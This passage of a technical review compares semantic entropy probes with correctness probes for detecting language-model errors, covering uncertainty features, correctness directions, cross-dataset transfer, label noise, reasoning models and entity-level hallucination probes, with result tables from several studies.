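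Removing a single pure uncertainty feature could sharply reduce accuracy. The most damaging removal reduced accuracy by 10.2 points in Llama, for a feature at layer 31, and by 8.7 points in Gemma. After excluding features whose removal hurt accuracy, the researchers removed 63 together, which lowered entropy by 0.38 and barely changed accuracy. Removing pure incorrectness features had almost no effect. The researchers tested 137 of them in Llama, one at a time, and accuracy changed by an average of −0.03 points. This would be expected if many of them were false positives, but a feature could also carry a real signal of error without affecting the next token.

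How well these features predict correctness matters more for probes. Patel and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict correctness from each kind of feature, one layer at a time. Regressions on pure incorrectness features performed near chance at every layer. A regression on three confounded features from layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 achieved by the entropy of the model's output. When the system answered only if this probe estimated at least a 60% chance that the answer was right, it answered 53% of the questions and got 81% of those right.

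The paper's claim that uncertainty and correctness are "distinct internal phenomena" is only partly convincing. The two can vary separately, but the features that best predict errors also track uncertainty. A correctness probe trained on these hidden states would probably get most of its useful signal from uncertainty.

### Entropy over four letters

Uncertainty in this study is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer letters, not semantic entropy. Computing it takes one pass and no sampling. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, with options in place of groups of answers. No two letters mean the same thing, so the answers don't need grouping, and the result should be close to the semantic entropy of many sampled one-letter answers.

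The multiple-choice format still changes what is being measured. A model that would name a different function for an obscure protein in every sample might choose confidently once it sees four options, because it can rule out three of them. The model also computes the letter probabilities directly from the last layer's hidden state, so the late layers have to contain the entropy of those probabilities. This helps explain why the strongest uncertainty features in those layers differed between the groups by more than six standard deviations, while the other two kinds of feature stayed below 0.8. Semantic entropy is harder to read from the hidden states because it depends on whole answers the model has not yet written.

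The study therefore doesn't show whether semantic entropy probes and correctness probes use different features. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the sorting on open-ended questions, using sampled semantic entropy instead of the letter probabilities.

Other evidence points towards a shared mechanism. In *SCIURus* (2024), Teplica, Liu and colleagues asked whether a model's uncertainty and the factuality of its answers come from separate circuits (groups of connected parts that do a particular job). They used zero-ablation, which sets a part's output to zero, and path patching, which replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from another run. Across eight models and five datasets, mostly of factual recall, they found that the same parts were responsible for both.

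The two findings are compatible because the same layers and attention heads can write several features into one hidden state. But sharing these components makes it less likely that a correctness probe can use information entirely separate from uncertainty.

### Neurons that carry semantic entropy

Han, Kossen and colleagues studied semantic entropy itself in *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, an early result from a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. A neuron here is a single number in the hidden state. To find the ones that matter, they trained linear probes with an $L_1$ penalty, which adds a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute weights:

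$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The probe was trained with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, so it uses only the few neurons that remain. The usual penalty on squared weights makes most weights small instead. Probes restricted to a very small set of neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as probes that used all of them.

Han and colleagues then found that intervening on these neurons changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers. This is stronger evidence than a probe score, which could come from a cue such as the yes-no format of many BioASQ questions. Altering a cue that merely accompanies uncertainty would not change the answers.

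These neurons may not be the only ones that carry semantic entropy. When several neurons hold the same information, an $L_1$ penalty tends to keep one or two and drop the rest, and it might keep different ones with another training set. An intervention can also make answers vary by disrupting the model, so the most persuasive intervention would lower entropy and leave the model's other abilities intact. Accuracy would still need a separate check, as the effects of removing confounded features in Llama show.

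The same penalty could help test the second Oxford explanation. A correctness probe limited to a few neurons would be much less able to learn the quirks of one dataset. If the restriction improved its transfer more than a semantic entropy probe's, that would suggest unhelpful cues were the problem.

### Correctness directions across tasks

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and an answer's score depends on how far its hidden state lies along that direction. If right and wrong answers differ along one direction for science questions and another for questions about common misconceptions, a probe trained on science questions will be of little use on questions about misconceptions.

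Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, measured these directions in five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to eight billion parameters. For each question, they gave the model the right answer and several wrong ones and recorded the hidden state at the end of each. They scaled every hidden state to length 1, subtracted the average for the wrong answers from the one for the right answer, and averaged the differences over up to 50 questions. The method involves no training, but its accuracy at choosing the right answer was within 2.1 percentage points of that of a logistic regression fitted to the same answers. Findings about these directions are therefore relevant to ordinary correctness probes.

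The researchers compared directions from ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU's high-school biology questions, and TruthfulQA. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, every pair was between -0.10 and 0.10. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, every pair was below 0.16. Directions overlapped more in Gemma-2-2B (0.30 between ARC and TruthfulQA) and Qwen-2.5-7B (0.31 between ARC and biology).

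A simplified calculation shows what such angles could do to a probe. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread, the gap between right and wrong hidden states is as large on the new task as on the old one, and the new gap has cosine $c$ with the probe's direction. The average gap in the probe's scores then shrinks by the factor $c$. If the AUROC on the training task was $A$, on the new task it becomes

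$$\Phi\big(c\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.60 at a cosine of 0.3, to 0.53 at 0.1, and to 0.50 if the directions were perpendicular. The signal for correctness would still be in the hidden state, but in a direction the probe ignores.

Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still give similar scores. For instance, the ARC direction has a low cosine with the direction calibrated on biology, yet it raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on biology from 40% to 61%. The biology direction brought no improvement. MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 calibration questions per subject, and a direction that doesn't work on its own subject is weak evidence of how the model represents correctness there.

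Noise also lowers the cosines. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average displacement on ARC is about 11 times the standard deviation of a typical coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates and 50 questions, noise alone would produce a displacement of about $\sqrt{4096/50}\approx 9$ standard deviations. Roughly two-thirds of the squared length would then be noise, so two estimates of the same ARC direction from different questions would have a cosine of only about a third. In two smaller models, however, the ratio barely fell when the researchers used 100 questions, which suggests less noise than this calculation does. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare repeated estimates from one task, so it is unclear how far below 1 a cosine must be to indicate a real difference.

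The TruthfulQA direction is more trustworthy in one respect, because on its own task it picked the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing by the probability of each answer's wording. But if it partly detects denials, as the probes of Cho and colleagues might, it would be nearly perpendicular to a direction for science answers even if the model had a single general representation of correctness.

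All of these answers came from the datasets. When Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from greedy decoding. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the result to the change in answer format, since the calibration answers were short and the generated ones varied in length. This explanation is plausible, and it would make answer format another dataset-specific cue.

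### Uncertainty that the samples miss

Semantic entropy can also differ from the uncertainty in a hidden state. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) sorts methods by where in the model's computation they measure uncertainty. A hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, and these probabilities over a whole answer determine how the meanings of sampled answers vary. Each step discards some information, so different hidden states can lead to samples that agree equally well.

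Liang and colleagues give the example of a maths question put to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. In principle, a probe of the hidden state could catch this kind of error.

A probe trained on sampled entropy could catch a wrong answer that the samples agree on, depending on what else the hidden state contains. Suppose 100 training questions have hidden states that encode uncertainty, and the sampled answers vary for 90 of them and agree for 10. The entropy labels are then "high" for the 90 and "low" for the 10. If nothing else in the hidden states separates the two groups, the probe's best estimate is a 90% chance of high entropy for all 100, so it flags the 10 as well. If those 10 answers are wrong, the probe detects errors that the entropy labels miss.

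But if another feature does separate them, training on entropy pushes the probe to use that feature and mark the 10 as safe. More training data would make this easier to learn. Kossen and colleagues expect larger training sets to help, but the extra data could bring the probe closer to sampled entropy while making it worse at catching these particular errors. Training on correctness labels would push the probe to flag the 10 if the answers were wrong.

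Liang and colleagues' larger experiment is better evidence of how common such cases are than one question put to a half-billion-parameter model. They trained correctness probes on three sets of inputs: measurements of how the meaning varied over 20 samples, those measurements plus token probabilities, and both plus the hidden state. The table gives the AUROCs on TriviaQA and on PopQA, a set of questions about named entities.

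| Dataset | Model | Samples only | Token probabilities added | Hidden state added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 |

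Adding the hidden state raised the score by 2.4 and 3.6 points for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and by less than a point for the other two models. On MMLU, the gains were close to zero. So the samples already contained most of the information about correctness that these probes could use. The hidden state helped most on confident errors, as the maths example would suggest. Here, though, "confident" meant high token probabilities rather than agreement between samples.

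The researchers also split the hidden state into a part that strongly affects the next token and a part that barely does. The second part predicted correctness well by itself, but combining it with the first improved predictions very little. This is further evidence against the idea that hidden states contain much information about errors that never affects the output, at least for factual questions and probes of this kind.

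### Evidence for the two Oxford explanations

The first explanation, that entropy is internal to the model and easier to read, has better support. The intervention on semantic entropy neurons suggests that hidden states contain something that controls how much the answers vary. The sparse-autoencoder results also support it, since uncertainty had much stronger features than incorrectness, although letter entropy is an unusually easy target. The maths example requires a small correction to this explanation, because the internal quantity is uncertainty, which sampled entropy measures imperfectly.

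But ease of prediction alone can't explain a lead that appears only on unseen datasets. The second explanation, dataset-specific cues, fits that pattern better but has less evidence behind it. The pure incorrectness features are weak, which is consistent with this explanation because it leaves a correctness probe little general signal beyond uncertainty. The nearly perpendicular correctness directions would directly explain why correctness probes do worse on unseen datasets, but much of the separation between those directions may come from noise and differences in wording.

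The second explanation also requires entropy directions to stay aligned across tasks, but Armstrong and colleagues measured only correctness directions. If entropy directions differ as much between tasks as correctness directions do, the angles cannot explain why semantic entropy probes transferred better. A fair test would estimate both kinds of direction from a model's own answers to the same questions, on several datasets, and repeat each estimate on separate questions to see how much of the difference is noise.

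## Later tests of whether correctness probes transfer

Kossen and colleagues suggested that correctness probes transfer badly because they learn cues that work only on the training data. If so, these probes should also transfer badly with newer models and other datasets. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on this by measuring how much worse correctness probes perform on new data, what reduces the loss, and whether sampled semantic entropy then does better. None of them repeats the Oxford comparison, because none trains both kinds of probe on one dataset and scores both on another.

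### A new dataset or a new answer format

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, ran the most systematic of these tests, changing one part of a correctness probe's design at a time. They used seven datasets with three answer formats: short factual answers (TriviaQA, PopQA and SciQ), yes or no (BoolQ and StrategyQA), and multiple choice (ARC and CommonsenseQA). They took about 1,000 questions from each dataset and trained the probes on 80% of them. They tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

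The researchers compared 19 kinds of input to the probe, all computed from a single greedy answer. One is the lookback ratio, which measures how each attention head divides its attention between the prompt and the answer so far. Another, internal variance, consists of only three numbers. The first is token entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The other two measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, in direction and in overall spread.

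The table lists AUROCs for linear probes on six of these inputs. The first column of scores averages all five models and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so only those two are directly comparable.

| Input to the probe | In-distribution | New dataset, same format | New dataset, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state of the last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
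| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Token entropy alone | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

Seven datasets give 42 ways to train on one and test on another, 10 within the same format and 32 across formats. The probe on the final hidden state did well on new datasets in the same format but lost 19 points when the format changed. The lookback ratio lost 27 points and fell close to chance.

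The inputs depend on the answer format, which helps to explain these losses. The last token is usually an option letter in a multiple-choice answer and "yes" or "no" in a yes-no answer, so the hidden states there will differ for reasons unrelated to correctness. The lookback ratio also varies with format. It is always 1 at the first token of an answer, because there is no earlier answer text to attend to, so its average over the answer depends partly on the answer's length.

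The Oxford test was mostly of the milder kind, because its four datasets consist mainly of short factual questions. The main exception is BioASQ, which has many yes-no questions and showed a particularly large gap between the two probes for Llama-2-7B. Some of the correctness probes' difficulty may therefore have come from a change in question format rather than subject.

### Probes with very few inputs

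Internal variance was the weakest of the first five inputs in-distribution, but it lost only 1.5 points when the format changed. A linear probe on three numbers has only four parameters, so it has limited capacity to learn that a model is bad at sport or that one dataset tends to use short dates. The small loss therefore supports the idea that dataset-specific cues cause the poor transfer. However, Srey and colleagues found that the ranking of inputs changed substantially with Gemma-3-12B, and no input was best in every setting.

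A probe with few inputs can also fail to transfer. A linear probe on one number can only rank answers from low to high or from high to low. If that number separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 on the new dataset, a probe whose weight has the wrong sign scores 0.30. The researchers saw such reversals with their single-number measures of how hidden states vary across layers. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the answers in the same test dataset in nearly opposite orders. The same problem probably explains why the probe on token entropy did worse than chance.

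A semantic entropy probe can't fail in this way. Its users assume in advance that high entropy means high risk, while a correctness probe learns from its training dataset whether each feature indicates a right or wrong answer. The assumption about entropy will be wrong for some questions, such as those with many right answers, but it doesn't change with the training data.

### Mistakes in word-overlap labels

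Poor training labels may also cause bad transfer, and they have little to do with the choice of correctness as a target. Srey and colleagues measured how often automatic labels agree with a human annotator's. The annotator compared 100 of Qwen-3-8B's answers from each of the three short-answer datasets with the reference answers, using web search where necessary.

The table shows the share of answers on which the automatic and human labels agreed. Cohen's kappa, in brackets, corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Rouge-1 measures single-word overlap and is close to the F1 score that Kossen and colleagues used for short answers. AlignScore is a model trained to judge whether two texts are factually consistent. The judging model is Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

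| Labelling method | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouge-1 | 85% (0.68) | 56% (0.24) | 95% (0.76) |
| AlignScore | 87% (0.73) | 60% (0.22) | 95% (0.76) |
| Judging model | 98% (0.96) | 94% (0.82) | 97% (0.88) |

Word overlap gave the wrong label to 15% of the TriviaQA answers and 44% of the SciQ answers. The researchers trained probes on each set of labels and kept the test labels fixed. Probes trained on the judging model's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. These probes had a small built-in advantage because the researchers treated the judging model's labels as the truth. That choice is reasonable, since the model agreed closely with the human annotator.

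A short calculation shows what such mistakes could have done to the Oxford correctness probes. Suppose half the training answers are right, and a random share $e$ of each half has the wrong label. The difference between the average hidden states of the two labelled groups then shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. Estimating the smaller difference with the same relative precision takes about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

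times as many examples. With $e = 0.15$, as on TriviaQA, this is about 2, so 2,000 noisy labels are worth roughly 1,000 clean ones. With $e = 0.44$, as on SciQ, it is about 69, and 2,000 labels are worth only 29.

If the Oxford labels were about as noisy as those on TriviaQA and the mistakes were random, they probably did little harm. Srey and colleagues found that probes on benchmark questions improved little beyond 128 to 256 training examples, although the Oxford probes had many more inputs and may have needed more examples. But labeling by word overlap tends to produce systematic mistakes, as in the earlier example of full dates, and training on more examples would only make a probe reproduce those mistakes more reliably.

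It is unclear how much of the semantic entropy probes' lead on short answers came from poor labels. The two studies share only one dataset, TriviaQA, and the Oxford prompts included five worked examples, which probably kept the answers closer in form to the reference answers. Rerunning the short-answer comparison with a model judging correctness would show how much of the lead remains.

Judging models also make mistakes. When Srey and colleagues checked labels for individual claims about books, they found that Gemini had marked every claim in the sample as true, which gives a kappa of 0. They switched to GPT-5.4-Mini for their experiments on longer text because it agreed more closely with the human annotator there.

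### From biographies to other subjects

In those experiments, three models wrote up to 512 tokens on each of 500 people, places, works and events. Gemini split the text into single factual claims, and GPT-5.4-Mini labelled each as true or not. The correctness probe was a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The researchers trained it on 256 claims from one set of biographies, then tested it on that set and on eight others, which covered artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks, films and a second group of biographies.

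The table compares this probe with sampled semantic entropy, which here uses five samples.

| Model | Probe, training set's biographies | Semantic entropy, same biographies | Probe, eight other sets | Semantic entropy, eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.782 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.668 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.741 | 0.726 | 0.594 | 0.626 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.562 | 0.634 |

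The correctness probe did better than sampled semantic entropy on familiar biographies for Qwen and Gemma, but worse for Llama. On the other eight sets, sampled semantic entropy did better for all three models. This resembles the Oxford results, where sampled semantic entropy also kept its accuracy on new questions while the correctness probe became less accurate.

The probe's fall from 0.782 to 0.620 with Qwen is partly due to a change in labelling, not just a failure to transfer. GPT-5.4-Mini had reference evidence to check the first set of biographies against, but not the other sets. It marked 33% of Qwen's claims as true in the first set and 67% in the second, although the two prompts differ only in asking for "a paragraph bio" or "a bio". The sets also cover different people, which may explain some of the increase.

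Comparing the probe with sampled semantic entropy helps allow for such differences, because semantic entropy has no training data and so can't fail to transfer. Between the two sets of Qwen's biographies, semantic entropy's AUROC fell by 10 points and the probe's by 13, so the probe's lead shrank only from 6.3 points to 2.9. On the remaining seven sets, which cover other subjects, the probe averaged 0.616, 5.9 points below semantic entropy's 0.675. It was especially far behind on landmarks and books, by more than 11 points each. Most of the probe's loss relative to semantic entropy therefore came with the change of subject.

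Training on more labeled claims from biographies improved performance mostly on biographies. When Srey and colleagues increased the training set from 64 to 256 claims, the Qwen probe's AUROC rose by 13 points on the first set of biographies and by 4 points on the other eight sets.

A more complex probe transferred worse. With 128 training claims, a small neural network scored higher than the linear probe on the first set of biographies (0.737 against 0.724) but lower on all eight others, averaging 0.572 against 0.608. Srey and colleagues write in their main text that higher-capacity probes generally transferred worse on the benchmark datasets, but in their appendix they say only that these probes did not consistently help. Kossen and colleagues had hoped that larger training sets would make complex probes practical, and these results suggest that the extra data would need to cover more subjects.

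The researchers also had other models read Qwen-3-8B's text and trained probes on the readers' hidden states. With Gemma-3-12B as the reader, a probe trained on the same kind of biography labels scored 0.751 on the first set and 0.625 on the others, compared with 0.782 and 0.620 for Qwen's own hidden states. A reader has no direct access to how uncertain Qwen was while writing, so most of what the correctness probe detects must be recognisable from the text. For example, claims with exact dates may be wrong more often than claims about a person's occupation, and a pattern like that could easily differ between biographies and landmarks.

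### Training on several datasets

Training a probe on several datasets makes it less likely to rely on the quirks of any one of them. Cho and colleagues found that correctness probes trained on a single dataset scored 0.39–0.66 on others. Joint training on several datasets raised these scores to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

This is evidence of better transfer only if the joint training left out the test dataset. If that training included questions from the test dataset's training set, the higher scores are in-distribution results, like those of Kadavath and colleagues after they added the test tasks to their training data. In addition, Cho and colleagues trained and tested on answers supplied by the datasets, which are easier to classify than a model's own answers.

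Srey and colleagues tested transfer more clearly in their long-text experiments. They trained probes on all seven benchmark datasets pooled together, about 7,000 labelled answers, and applied them to the claims without any training on long text. The table gives average AUROCs on the eight sets other than the first biographies.

| Method | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
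| Hidden-state probe, 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Hidden-state probe, seven benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal variance probe, seven benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Sampled semantic entropy, no training | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Training the hidden-state probe on 7,000 labels from seven datasets gave slightly worse results than training it on 256 claims from biographies. The change from short answers to claims in long text is large, so pooling datasets might still help with a smaller change, such as a new set of trivia questions. But training on several benchmarks is clearly not a general solution for correctness probes on hidden states.

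The probe on internal variance did much better with Qwen and Llama, but its advantage seems to come from token entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one of its three inputs. Token entropy alone, without any training, scored as well or slightly better on all three models, so the correctness labels added nothing useful here. Because this result concerns token entropy rather than semantic entropy, it does not directly support the Oxford probes, but it fits the earlier evidence that uncertainty is the more general signal in hidden states.

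Developers can also collect labels from the new dataset instead of relying on transfer. This may take fewer labels than the Oxford training sets contain. On GPT-2, Cho and colleagues' detector based on average hidden states reached 0.69 on TruthfulQA with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. On Qwen2-7B, it reached 0.907 with 400, compared with 0.894 for logistic regression. These scores are again for supplied answers. On biographies written by Qwen-3-8B itself, a probe trained with 64 labels reached only 0.648, so a developer will probably need a few hundred.

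### Reasoning models and the length of their answers

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested transfer on larger and more recent models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (27 billion), which write out their reasoning before they answer. The four benchmarks were TriviaQA, Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA (both multiple-choice questions from many academic fields).

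The correctness probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The researchers fitted it on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark and used another 256 to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights. They then applied it unchanged to the other three benchmarks.

| Method | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe, in-distribution | 0.810 | 0.792 |
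| Correctness probe, transfer | 0.649 | 0.659 |
| Sampled semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| Token entropy | 0.683 | 0.728 |
| Number of tokens generated | 0.701 | 0.677 |
| U-Lens | 0.732 | 0.743 |

The probe detected errors far better than sampling on the benchmark it was trained on, but worse on the others. Even counting the tokens in a response, which takes no training or extra computation, detected errors better than the transferred probe. The researchers tuned the penalty for each probe, so the result can't be due to an untuned penalty, as it might be in the Oxford study. However, they tuned it on the training benchmark, and the best penalty there may not be the best one for transfer.

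The averages hide large differences between pairs of benchmarks. For a third model, Magistral Small, the probe trained on MMLU-Pro scored 0.827 on Omni-MATH, slightly above the 0.824 scored by the probe trained on Omni-MATH itself. But the Omni-MATH probe scored 0.465 on TriviaQA, which is worse than guessing. A developer who tried only one new benchmark could easily conclude that the probe transfers perfectly or not at all.

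Response length explains some of the successes. These models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. The median wrong response was between 1.3 and 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. To control for length, Braun and colleagues sorted the responses to each benchmark into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

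In Gemma 4, the probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.711 on MMLU-Pro overall but only 0.461 within the length groups, so its overall performance must have come almost entirely from giving longer responses higher risk scores. Across all pairs of benchmarks, the transferred probe's average for Gemma fell from 0.649 overall to 0.591 within the length groups, while sampled semantic entropy fell only from 0.683 to 0.658.

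Length is still a useful sign of error for these models, so a probe can reasonably use it, but the probe could fail if a developer changed the prompt to ask for shorter reasoning. Similarly, ReDeEP had the leading score on RAGTruth as a whole but did less well within the separate tasks.

The best method in the table uses no correctness labels. The U-Lens starts from published lists of words that express doubt or certainty, such as "ambiguous" and "undisputed". For each word, Braun and colleagues work out which direction in the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce it. They subtract the average direction for certainty from the one for doubt, and repeat this for four types of doubt, such as missing information and conflicting evidence. The risk score is

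$$S = A\cdot \bar H$$

where $A$ measures how well the hidden state at the end of the reasoning aligns with the four directions, and $\bar H$ is the average token entropy over the reasoning.

The U-Lens has no weights fitted to one benchmark that could transfer poorly to another. Like a probe, it needs only one generation per question. It beat token entropy by 4.9 points for Gemma 4 and 1.5 points for Qwen3.5, which suggests that the hidden state contains some information about uncertainty that the token probabilities don't. Braun and colleagues did not train a probe on semantic entropy, so it is unclear whether one would outperform the U-Lens.

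### Correctness probes under another name

Braun and colleagues credit their correctness probe to Kossen and colleagues. This is understandable, because the Oxford study did train correctness probes, though as a comparison for the semantic entropy probes it is known for. The fall from 0.81 to 0.65 is consistent with the Oxford claim about transfer, but a reader who sees the Oxford paper's name next to those figures could take them as evidence against it.

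*OpenHalDet* calls a correctness probe a "Semantic Entropy Probe", which can cause the same confusion more directly. The benchmark compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets that cover questions, summaries, code and tool calls. GPT-4o-mini compares each response with the reference answers and labels it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The binary evaluation excludes abstentions.

When a probe that is called a semantic entropy probe but trained on correctness beats another correctness probe, the training target can't explain the difference. The cause must be something else, such as the layer, the token or the type of classifier. The name can also mislead developers about the labelling required, because this probe needs a correctness label for every training answer and a real semantic entropy probe does not.

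## Correctness labels and sampling in long answers

On new datasets, sampled semantic entropy has mostly done better than correctness probes. The clearest exception is for long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They labelled far more text, and in finer detail, than the researchers who built the earlier probes. On Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

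Long answers here are up to 2,048 tokens, whereas the longest in the Oxford study by Kossen and colleagues were single sentences. An answer of several paragraphs usually mixes true and false statements, so one label for the whole answer gives little information about where the errors are.

### Labelling the entities

The researchers started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and added about ten times as many of their own. The new prompts cover narrow topics in fields such as law, medicine and history, along with biographies, requests for references and landmark court cases. Every prompt ends with a request for as many specific details as possible. Each model generated its answers at a temperature of 0.1, so it nearly always produced its most likely wording.

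Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then checked the answers using web search. It copied out each name, date, place, quantity or citation, looked for evidence, and marked the item as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Each item also had to be right in its context, so a real year attached to the wrong event counted as an error. Obeso and colleagues treated both "not supported" and "impossible to verify" as hallucinated.

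Claude occasionally checked statements that the answer did not contain, so the researchers searched the answer for the exact words of each copied phrase and discarded phrases they could not find. They gave each token in the remaining phrases the label of its entity.

A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a second check, the researchers rewrote Wikipedia passages and planted 904 errors in them. Claude marked 729 of these (81%) and labelled all 729 as wrong. It also flagged 15.8% of the entities the researchers had left unchanged.

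### Linear probes and adapted models

The linear probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of each token, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's risk score is the highest score among its tokens. Using the highest score suits phrases like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

The training loss combines two terms:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

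Here $p_i$ is the probe's score for token $i$, $y_i$ is the token's label, $y_s$ is the label of entity $s$, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression. The first term covers every token and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of the rest. The second covers only the highest-scoring token in each entity. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from all the tokens and then increasingly from the highest-scoring one in each entity.

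The other variant also changes the language model. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights and trains only those matrices. The researchers added these matrices to every layer below the classifier and trained them together with the classifier. A LoRA probe is not strictly a probe, because training changes the hidden states to make errors easier to detect.

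Unlike a linear probe, the adapters can also change the model's answers. With the default settings on Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's answers over the original's only 34.4% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities raised these figures to 52.8% and 71.2%, while the AUROC for detecting errors fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

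### Scores on long answers

The table gives AUROCs for the two Llama models. The researchers kept both HealthBench (medical conversations) and MATH (mathematics problems) out of training. Token entropy is the highest next-token entropy within the entity or, on MATH, within the whole response.

| Test set | Model | Sampled semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
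| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.604 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
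| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.689 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The headline figure of 0.90 comes from the LoRA probe, but most of that probe's lead over semantic entropy does not require adapting the model. On LongFact with Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe scores 15 points higher than semantic entropy, and LoRA adds another 4.

The study tests the Llama models and three models from other families, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. On LongFact, linear probes on these three scored 0.82 to 0.85 and LoRA probes scored 0.87 to 0.89, after training on only 2,000 labelled answers each. However, the tables give semantic entropy scores only for the two Llama models, so the comparison with sampling covers one family.

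The probes can tell right from wrong within a single type of entity. When Obeso and colleagues scored dates, people, organisations and other types separately, the AUROCs were broadly similar. The probes' performance therefore doesn't come only from learning that some types, such as citations, are usually wrong.

The HealthBench results are the most surprising, because the probes did no worse on questions they had not trained on. By contrast, the probe that Srey and colleagues trained on 256 biography claims fell behind sampled semantic entropy on other subjects. The probes for the two Llama models trained on about 25,000 answers on many subjects, including medicine, so they had already seen HealthBench's subject, though not its prompts. These results fit the theory that correctness probes transfer badly because they learn the quirks of narrow training data.

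Linear probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 10 points lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 5 points below probes trained on short ones. A developer therefore can't replace long labelled answers with cheaper short ones without losing accuracy on long answers.

Srey and colleagues also cite *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025), by Jiatong Han and others, as showing that linear probes on hidden states can detect factual errors in long text. Its probes score claims instead of entities, and its transfer tests cover only long answers.

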